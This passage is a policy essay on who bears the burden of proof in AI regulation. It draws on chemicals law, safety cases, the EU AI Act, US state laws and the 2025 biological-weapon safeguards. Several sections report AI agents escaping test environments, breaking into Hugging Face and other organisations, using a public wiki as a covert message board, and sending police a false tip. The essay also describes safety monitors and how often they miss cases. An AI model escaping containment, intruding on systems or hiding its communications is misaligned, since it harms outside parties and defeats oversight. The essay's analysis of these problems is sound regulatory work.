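In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in a press release that more resistance could have very serious consequences for public health. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban in 2002 in *Pfizer* (case T-13/99). Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that authorities may act without conclusive evidence that a danger is real and before it has hurt anyone. But they may not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded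 on mere conjecture", and they must first get as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may overrule their scientific advisers if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

The Council had described the ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after more research. In 2006 the EU extended it to all antibiotics used to promote growth.

Under the *Pfizer* test, a regulator could probably restrict the medicines chatbot after a laboratory study showed that it misreads children's doses, even if nobody knew how often parents would ask about them. The regulator probably couldn't do so just because new technology may have effects nobody has imagined. The test therefore allows little precaution against such unknown effects unless the legislature makes missing information a sufficient reason to regulate, as Congress did in section 5 of TSCA.

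Human extinction caused by AI is a harder case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate this danger. The article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court applying the *Pfizer* test would have to decide whether such opinions are scientific evidence or conjecture. Experiments in which AI systems evade restrictions would probably carry more weight because, like the rat study, they test one step in the feared chain of events.

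### When the regulator has to rule out every milder option

In the United States, EPA lost a case in which the evidence of danger was much stronger. It began work on an asbestos rule in 1979, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 EPA banned most asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

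The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But TSCA at the time required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The court held that EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each. EPA had compared the ban only with no further regulation.

The court also criticised EPA for counting lives saved only until 2000, although asbestos diseases take decades to appear. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The court also faulted the agency for declining to consider the harm from substitutes, even though some were known carcinogens.

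Some of this criticism was fair, including the point about substitutes. But ruling out every milder option is a heavy burden when information is scarce. To refuse the chatbot under such a law, the regulator would have to show that warning labels, an age limit and checks by pharmacists would all be inadequate, even if nobody had tried any of them.

Rothschild (2024) recounts that EPA stopped using its power to ban chemicals after the ruling, and that people long regarded TSCA as a law with no practical force. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

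A regulator can also lose in court when it is only seeking information. In March 2022, EPA ordered seven companies to test 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production. One test, estimated to cost $288,283, involved feeding it to quail to see whether long-term exposure affected their reproduction. The companies' trade association challenged that test, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside in July 2024 in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

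The court agreed that EPA needed the data but objected that EPA had kept many of its reasons out of the public record, including its cost estimate and its explanation of why non-animal methods would not work. EPA disclosed these only after the association sued, and the court would not consider them.

On another point EPA won. The association argued that EPA should first have shown that birds encounter the chemical at potentially toxic levels. The court replied that this "reverses the TSCA's allocation of burdens", because Congress had made manufacturers responsible for developing the information. (One of the three judges did not join this part of the opinion.)

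The Vinyl Institute, which won the case, noted afterwards that the court had set fairly easy requirements for reissuing the order. EPA could meet many of them by publishing reasons it already had. But more than two years had passed since the order, and EPA had missed its June 2023 deadline for evaluating the chemical. An AI company might replace its model several times in two years. If legislators want AI regulators to be able to order tests, they should give them a short, exact list of what they have to publish, and consider requiring companies to begin the tests during an appeal.

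### Safety cases

Operators in several dangerous industries already bear the burden of persuasion. They have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The regulator decides whether to accept each one.

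Some AI researchers want developers to do the same. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that the developer of an advanced model could make. It could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, it could rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had earned people's trust. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers will no longer be able to use it as their models become more capable.

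For the medicines chatbot, the company might claim that no more than one answer in 10,000 will lead a patient to take a dangerous dose. It could support this with two narrower claims:

- No more than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous.
- Pharmacists catch at least nine out of ten dangerous answers before the patient acts on them.

About 3,000 independent test answers, none of them dangerous, would support the first claim at 95% confidence. The second claim requires a study of pharmacists. If they come to trust the chatbot and catch only half of its dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers that get past them could be one in 2,000, five times the company's limit. Another million test questions would not reveal this problem, but a reviewer can see from the safety case that its conclusion depends on the pharmacists.

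Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI developer with a launch date to meet could easily make the same mistake. The regulator therefore needs experts who will look for flaws in the argument. It also needs a rule that an incomplete case fails, because otherwise the developer would only have to write a report and would not bear the burden of proof.

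### Orders to produce evidence

A safety case relies on evidence the developer chose to collect. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (July 2026) argues that companies often have little incentive to generate evidence that would reveal harm. Existing records do not solve this problem, because a log of what a system did is not enough to determine what it would have done with different users or questions.

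The society recommends giving regulators the power to make companies generate evidence about high-risk systems. For example, a regulator could require a company to test whether its model can identify people in an anonymised health dataset, or to measure how reliable an AI tutor's guidance is. The society also wants companies to test systems in the settings where people use them, and regulators to employ statisticians who can judge the results.

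Like section 4 of TSCA, this power determines who produces the evidence but not who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. It also requires a regulator responsible for the product. The society points out that neither of England's two main education regulators has an explicit mandate to assess the reliability of AI used in teaching. In practice the burden falls on individual teachers, who lack the information and tools to judge these products.

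The D.C. Circuit's account of test orders suggests a reasonable way to divide the burden for AI. The regulator has to explain publicly what it needs to know and why existing information is not enough. The burden then shifts to the company, which must run the test or submit studies that answer the question. This seems fair because the developer has the model and can usually test it more cheaply than anyone else. For a release that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, the default in section 5 seems better, where the regulator restricts the release if the information is insufficient.

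### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Critics object that nobody can prove the absence of danger, so a developer who has to prove safety could never release anything. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), a law firm's summary of rulings on pesticides and similar products, explains that European courts also consider proof of zero risk practically impossible, so authorities can't require it before they relax a restriction. Together with *Pfizer*, this means that neither side has to be certain. TSCA doesn't require certainty either, since a company may proceed once EPA finds that a new chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk.

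The objection is more serious for rare catastrophes. Testing cannot rule out very rare failures, so a developer who must rule them out by testing will always lose, as will a regulator who must show that an unprecedented catastrophe is likely. The legislature therefore decides the outcome when it assigns the burden, and it should say so openly.

A regulator can reduce the problem by asking for evidence that developers can get, such as the results of attacks by experts who have already succeeded against a model known to be dangerous.

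### Does the burden protect large companies?

A test costs about the same whatever the size of the company paying for it. The quail study would cost 0.06% of annual revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, and 29% for one with sales of $1 million. Rules that require a lot of evidence can therefore keep small competitors out of a market.

Chemicals law offers some ways to share the cost of testing. Under section 4, as codified in the U.S. Code, EPA may let companies appoint one of them to run a test for all. The quail study would cost each company about $41,000 if seven split it equally. A company that later gets an exemption because its chemical is equivalent must pay a fair share of the cost. If the companies cannot agree on the amount, EPA sets it, considering their market shares and the effect on competition.

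Companies that build products on the same AI model could share the cost of testing the model. Each product would still need its own tests, because the products have different users.

REACH requires more data from companies that produce more of a substance, and tonnage is a rough measure of how many people will be exposed to it. An AI regulator could require more evidence as the number of users grows. This would suit the medicines chatbot but not a model that might help someone build a weapon, because one user could be enough to cause the harm.

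Rules can also protect established companies by exempting products already on sale. Section 5 of TSCA covers new chemicals and significant new uses of old ones. For other existing uses, EPA has to show an unreasonable risk. Rothschild writes that the vast majority of chemicals have never been tested for safety. A newcomer with a safer substitute may therefore face more scrutiny than the maker of the existing product. This would matter less in AI if the law treated each replacement model as new, because developers replace their models often.

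### Chemicals stay the same, but AI systems change

When EPA ordered the quail test in 2022, it cited a 1979 study in which researchers injected the chemical into eggs. The study was still relevant 43 years later because the chemical had not changed. By contrast, a test of GPT-4o could be out of date within months. The Royal Statistical Society says AI performance can drift even between updates, and calls one-off approval "often a weak form of oversight".

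A chemical is more stable than an AI system, but its risks can still change as people find new uses for it. The Toxic Substances Control Act therefore requires a company to notify EPA again before making a chemical for what EPA has designated a "significant new use". EPA considers whether a new use would increase people's exposure or change how they are exposed when it decides which uses to designate. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to notify it before giving a system a new tool or a new group of users.

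Evidence about one product may apply to a similar one. Before ordering the quail test, EPA looked for data on seven chemicals that resembled trichloroethane. It also had data on mammals, and the court faulted it for not explaining publicly why the mammal data could not be used for birds. Toxicologists explain that birds and mammals differ too much in anatomy and physiology. AI researchers have no comparable theory of when two models are similar enough for one's test results to apply to the other.

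Until they do, a developer can compare an update directly with the version it replaces. The Royal Statistical Society recommends that organisations have a defined method for doing this before the new version goes live. Suppose the approved chatbot gets 1% of questions wrong, and the regulator will accept an increase of up to half a percentage point. If the update is just as good, asking each version about 4,900 questions gives the update an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. A company could do that for every update. If the failure rate were instead one in a million and the regulator accepted an increase of half that rate, each version would need about 49 million questions.

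In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that scientific evidence can become insufficient when new findings cast doubt on earlier conclusions, which allows a government to act provisionally again. An AI law could go further and end a system's approval whenever the developer makes a substantial change, unless the developer shows that the new version is no worse. The burden would then fall on the company that chose to change the system and knows most about the change. The regulator would find it difficult to define "substantial", because changes that look minor can matter, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

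## What do current AI laws do when evidence is missing?

Neither the EU AI Act nor the recent American state laws on advanced AI require developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model, such as the one a medicines chatbot might run on. Instead, they deal with missing evidence partly by imposing some duties once a model reaches a certain size, whether or not anyone has shown that it is dangerous. Under other provisions, officials can demand evidence, and developers are asked to allow for errors in their tests or must publish what they know.

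### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring capabilities is slow and often inconclusive, so the Act also uses a proxy that developers can calculate in advance. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

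Engineers usually estimate this figure by multiplying together the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), the number of word fragments in the training data, and six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion fragments comes to 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A model of the same size trained on 16 trillion fragments comes to 0.96 × 10²⁵, just under it, although the two would probably behave almost identically.

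A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. For example, it might show that a model trained mostly on speech recordings is far behind the leading models at reasoning and programming. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the duties apply. The developer therefore has the burden of proof only on whether it owes these duties, and it can still release the model if it loses the argument.

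The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) lists some of the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy. This power matters because a compute threshold misses some dangerous models. A small model trained on data about viruses could be more useful to a terrorist than a much larger one trained on novels. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to answer.

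The threshold also covers models that are no longer exceptional. The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the Act. The experts who led drafting of its safety chapter expected the duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

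California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold because it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The stated gap looks wrong, because some models had already passed 10²⁵, which is only one order of magnitude lower.

Carey mainly objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a property of certain models, when the term stands for not knowing what those models will do. In finance, where the term has a longer history, it means that one institution's failure could bring down others, and there are past crises to study. The systemic risks of AI are more speculative and include harm to democracy and fundamental rights, which is hard to measure. Carey argues that the Act therefore writes uncertainty into law without resolving it, and that a model's compliance may give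 people false confidence in its safety.

This seems right about the label, since the definition of high-impact capabilities compares models with one another and does not show how dangerous any of them is. If every leading model became twice as dangerous, the same models would have high-impact capabilities. A proxy that measures danger poorly can still be a reasonable way to decide which companies to question first, because those that can afford the largest training runs can usually afford to test the resulting models. Carey does not want to leave these models unregulated either.

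Carey also objects that the Act separates models from the systems people build with them. The developer of the model underneath the medicines chatbot must assess systemic risks, but the company selling the chatbot does not. The chatbot faces strict rules only if it fits one of the Act's high-risk categories, so a product could cause the feared harm without anyone having examined it closely.

The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows this gap in supervision. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now generally also supervises systems built on such a model if the same company or corporate group develops both. The amendment doesn't extend this supervision to a chatbot company that rents its model from another company, and it doesn't add duties for products outside the high-risk categories.

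### Powers to demand evidence

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. The table lists its powers and how it had used them by December 6.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | It needs them to assess compliance | First requests on August 24 |
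| Evaluate a model, including through access to it (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | None reported |
| Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | None reported |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules, gave misleading answers or refused access | None reported |

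Missing information alone can justify an evaluation, but only after the AI Office has gathered information under Article 91, found it insufficient to assess whether the developer is complying, and consulted a board of representatives from the member states. Even without a gap in the developer's answers, the Office can evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate a systemic risk across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

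The Act lets the Commission carry out an evaluation when it lacks information, but the Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". An inconclusive evaluation may not meet that standard. US law on new chemicals is stricter, since a lack of information is itself a reason to restrict the chemical.

The EU AI Act requires that restricting or recalling a model be necessary and appropriate, but it sets no separate standard of evidence. A court would probably still want some scientific basis, as European courts do in other fields. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen adds that officials would normally hold a structured dialogue first,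 in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that gives incomplete answers risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to assess its model, so it can't make its position safer by withholding information.

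The Commission began by asking developers for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters of August 24 were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that officials asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Officials also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

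The first difficult cases came from the summer's hacking incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

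As of December 6, the European Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and begun testing them, so European officials were getting some evidence of their own.

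Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. But it also requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as breaches of that duty. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers will be weakest before a model's release, when the least is known about it.

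The Act's exemption is meant to leave researchers alone while their work stays in the laboratory, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches real organisations therefore fits the exemption poorly. The companies could answer that they never meant to test in the real world, and a court may have to decide whether their intention matters.

### Allowances for error

The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign promise to assess each systemic risk before release and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the scientific data do "not yet permit a complete assessment".

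The Code's main tool for dealing with missing evidence is the safety margin, extra caution built into a limit to allow for measurement error. Developers divide each risk into tiers, usually by capability, and decide what safeguards each tier requires. When they compare a model with a tier, the Code asks them to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and safeguards that people may get around. It also suggests checking how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

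Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of difficult laboratory-planning tasks. In the developer's own test, its new model completes 15%. After earlier models were released, outside experts got them to score about a third higher than the developer had, and the same increase would put the new model at 20%. The developer should then apply the stronger safeguards.

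The Code understandably does not set the size of the margin, because the right margin depends on the test and on what happens if the test is wrong. But this means the developer decides how much error to allow for, as well as choosing the tiers and running most of the tests. Carey similarly complains that the Act in general lets private companies decide what systemic risk means. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking each developer to publish how far off its past assessments were and to use a margin at least that large.

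Developers must also estimate in their safety frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Experts have tended to underestimate how fast AI progresses, so a developer that plans to have safeguards ready by the middle of the range may well have them ready too late.

The Code makes less work for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Developers normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this for a particular risk if the new model meets three conditions:

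- They foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the older model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- They know of no other difference that could be expected to increase the risk.

This is sensible when the models really are alike, because repeating the tests would produce little new evidence. However, the second condition depends on benchmarks, which can miss a change in behaviour. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o had generally looked good on the standard tests. Small differences can also add up. If each new model scores one point higher than the last and the developer dismisses every increase as negligible, the tenth new model scores ten points higher than the original. Comparing each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated would prevent this.

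When a developer looks for qualified outside evaluators and can't find any, the Code allows it to go ahead but asks it to consider the added uncertainty in deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer with a launch date to meet may judge the risk acceptable despite that uncertainty.

Checking developers' safety margins takes expertise. The drafters recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also thought nobody at the Office had the job of following the latest developments in AI, because its staff were always working to urgent deadlines. Without enough experts, the Office would have to accept most safety margins as the developers calculated them.

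### Disclosure and audits in three American states

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less of developers than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that legislators removed some of the most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

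| Law | Takes effect | Main sources of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure. A start-up with a very capable model could therefore avoid most of the requirements until its revenue passed that threshold. The New York details come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

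None of the three laws makes release depend on an official's approval. In California, a developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of a new model's catastrophic risks before or when it releases the model. The state can penalise a developer that fails to publish the report, makes false statements about these risks or breaks its own framework. It can't block a release on the grounds that the assessment is weak.

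The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes SB 53 as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Both descriptions fit a law that collects evidence for later decisions, but they offer less reassurance about a model that is already dangerous.

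### Are the disclosures informative?

The fullest assessment of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), who see the law as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks what they say. Ziosi and colleagues consider this a critical first step, but they say California needs to get better at evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

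Checking compliance is the weak part so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Companies also have an incentive to make vague commitments, because a company that promises to run 10,000 tests breaks its promise if it runs 9,000, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly break it at all.

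Even an honest summary may contain little usable evidence. A company can report that it found no sign of dangerous capabilities without stating how many independent trials it ran, or whether its testers could detect the capability in a model known to have it. Without that information, a reader can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate or a likelihood ratio. California could fix this with little extra effort by requiring every report to include it.

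Incident reports also leave gaps in the evidence. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths and injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase such a risk. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent breaks into another company's servers but hurts nobody, the break-in may not qualify. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI disclosed it. It learned of an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages, because researchers published their findings.

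A shorter reporting deadline would not solve this problem, or help when companies don't notice an incident. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, and neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have shortened that delay. The tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. A duty to monitor agents closely would help more.

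The EU's reporting duty is broader, but its deadline is vaguer. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report after its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but according to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say when it received the report. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Code of Practice sets exact deadlines for initial reports, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, but only signatories have agreed to them.

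Audits could make disclosures more reliable. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether a company did what it said it would. The audit won't determine whether the company's commitments were good enough, and by then the models will be about two years newer than the ones legislators had in mind. California has enacted two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 covers organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

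California's government already wants to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November 18 for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing from training through deployment, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. These proposals, which are not law, resemble the parts of SB 1047 that were most controversial two years earlier.

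Supporters of SB 53 could say the approach is working, since California collected evidence first and is now proposing stricter rules. But it is hard to tell how much the mandatory disclosures contributed. The announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, and the best-known of these became public through the companies' own statements.

### Postponing the rules

Lawmakers can also respond to missing evidence by waiting. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices. Regulation 2026/1744, which the EU adopted on July 8, postponed the first date to late 2027 and the second to 2028.

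The rules for high-risk systems were delayed mainly because companies didn't yet know what they would have to do to comply. According to the regulation's preamble, the technical standards companies need and the national bodies that assess compliance were both late, which made the rules more burdensome than expected. Nobody had found that high-risk systems were safer than legislators had thought. The delay gives companies time to learn what the law requires, but it doesn't by itself produce any evidence about how their systems behave.

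The same regulation also added a ban on AI systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent or to make child sexual abuse material, and on systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The EU acted quickly on this harm because it was already visible and widespread, while postponing duties meant to reveal hidden harms. Critics of waiting for evidence warn about this pattern, though it is easy to defend politically.

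If the medicines chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it still has to meet the EU's existing rules for such devices, and only the additional AI requirements are delayed. A hiring tool is not covered by comparable product-safety rules, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to it.

Britain has put off general AI legislation for longer. It relies on existing regulators, so if the chatbot counted as a medical device, the medicines regulator would deal with it. For the most advanced models, Britain has the AI Security Institute. The drafters of the EU's Code praise the institute for recruiting leading experts although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should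 come before a British AI bill.

The British arrangement is better than waiting, because the institute produces evidence in the meantime, but it depends on developers' cooperation. The EU has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but, in the drafters' view, too few people to use them.

### Use inside companies

All of these laws are weakest before release, when a developer may already be using a new model internally. Thousands of copies can be writing code and running experiments, with access to the company's systems. The EU's research exemption may cover much of this activity, although signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to assess risks throughout development.

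California's SB 53 covers internal use to some extent. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries give officials some warning, but the law does not let them stop the internal use.

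Ziosi and colleagues also say that California will need to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces the next generation of AI. If a company's models improved quickly in this way, a quarterly summary could be out of date before anyone read it. Officials would also learn little from a training compute threshold about how the company was using the model. Under the November recommendations, the state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

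Two California bills introduced on December 7, 2026 take up parts of this agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 is much more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that companies can use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. It could also limit how fast capabilities advance. The government would adjust those limits over time, somewhat like the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend.

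Mowshowitz supports SB 27 but would not have supported a bill like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That danger remains, because officials would have to set the limits without knowing what speed is safe. They would also need information from inside the companies to enforce the limits, and quarterly summaries are unlikely to provide enough.

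## What happened when developers could not rule out a dangerous capability?

Developers sometimes restrict a model before any law requires it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had established that the danger was real. Researchers have since run a laboratory trial relevant to the question, so the companies' decisions can be compared with its results.

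### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. In 2025, one of its thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic also required these protections for any model that it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

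Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the capability threshold for Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that the company could rule out needing them. This was harder to judge for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The catalogue entry *System card* lists Anthropic's tests, including trials of how much the model helped people, attempts by experts to get dangerous assistance from it, and written virology problems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks for weapons work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a precaution.

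At the same time, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary protections because that model's gains were more modest. No finite set of tests could have proved Sonnet 4 harmless either, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would have to restrict every model. In practice, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it had improved markedly and was close enough to the threshold that testers were unsure.

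The main safeguard was a set of separate AI models that scanned users' messages and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of biological content. Anthropic wanted to stop long, repeated assistance, not the retrieval of single facts that anyone can look up. It also paid outsiders to find ways around the blocks and tightened security against theft of Opus 4's weights. The system blocked some legitimate questions by mistake, which Anthropic expected to affect only "a narrow range of traffic", and the company had to pay for extra computing. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

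OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. The company's threshold was whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models, but all of them beat the average human score. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, it scored higher than the other models tested but lower than the median expert. Seven specialists also spent three to five hours each with a version without refusal training. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skills and that some of its errors could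 set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI decided on the safeguards because its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model over it. It gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, when it launched GPT-5's "thinking" model soon afterwards.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse help with weapons and to withhold detailed practical help on high-risk biology that also has peaceful uses, such as vaccine research. Some scientists therefore lost help even when the safeguards worked as intended. Two monitoring models checked all of the agent's traffic. On deliberately difficult examples, about 35% of what the second monitor flagged was acceptable, and it missed about 16% of what it should have caught. OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to reduce the number of misses.

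In ordinary use, false alarms probably make up a much larger share of the blocks, because hardly anyone is trying to build a weapon. If one biology conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 84% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, then in a million conversations it would block 84 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. OpenAI was building a programme to give vetted researchers fuller access, which would reduce wrongful blocks for those who qualified.

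OpenAI also tested novices, but only with written quizzes. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on making biological weapons, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On the first topic, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. On the second, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and the margins of error on the first topic are compatible with anything from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain. Because the contractors used a near-final version of the product, a small gain could mean either that the model could not help much or that the safeguards were working.

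### A trial in a real laboratory

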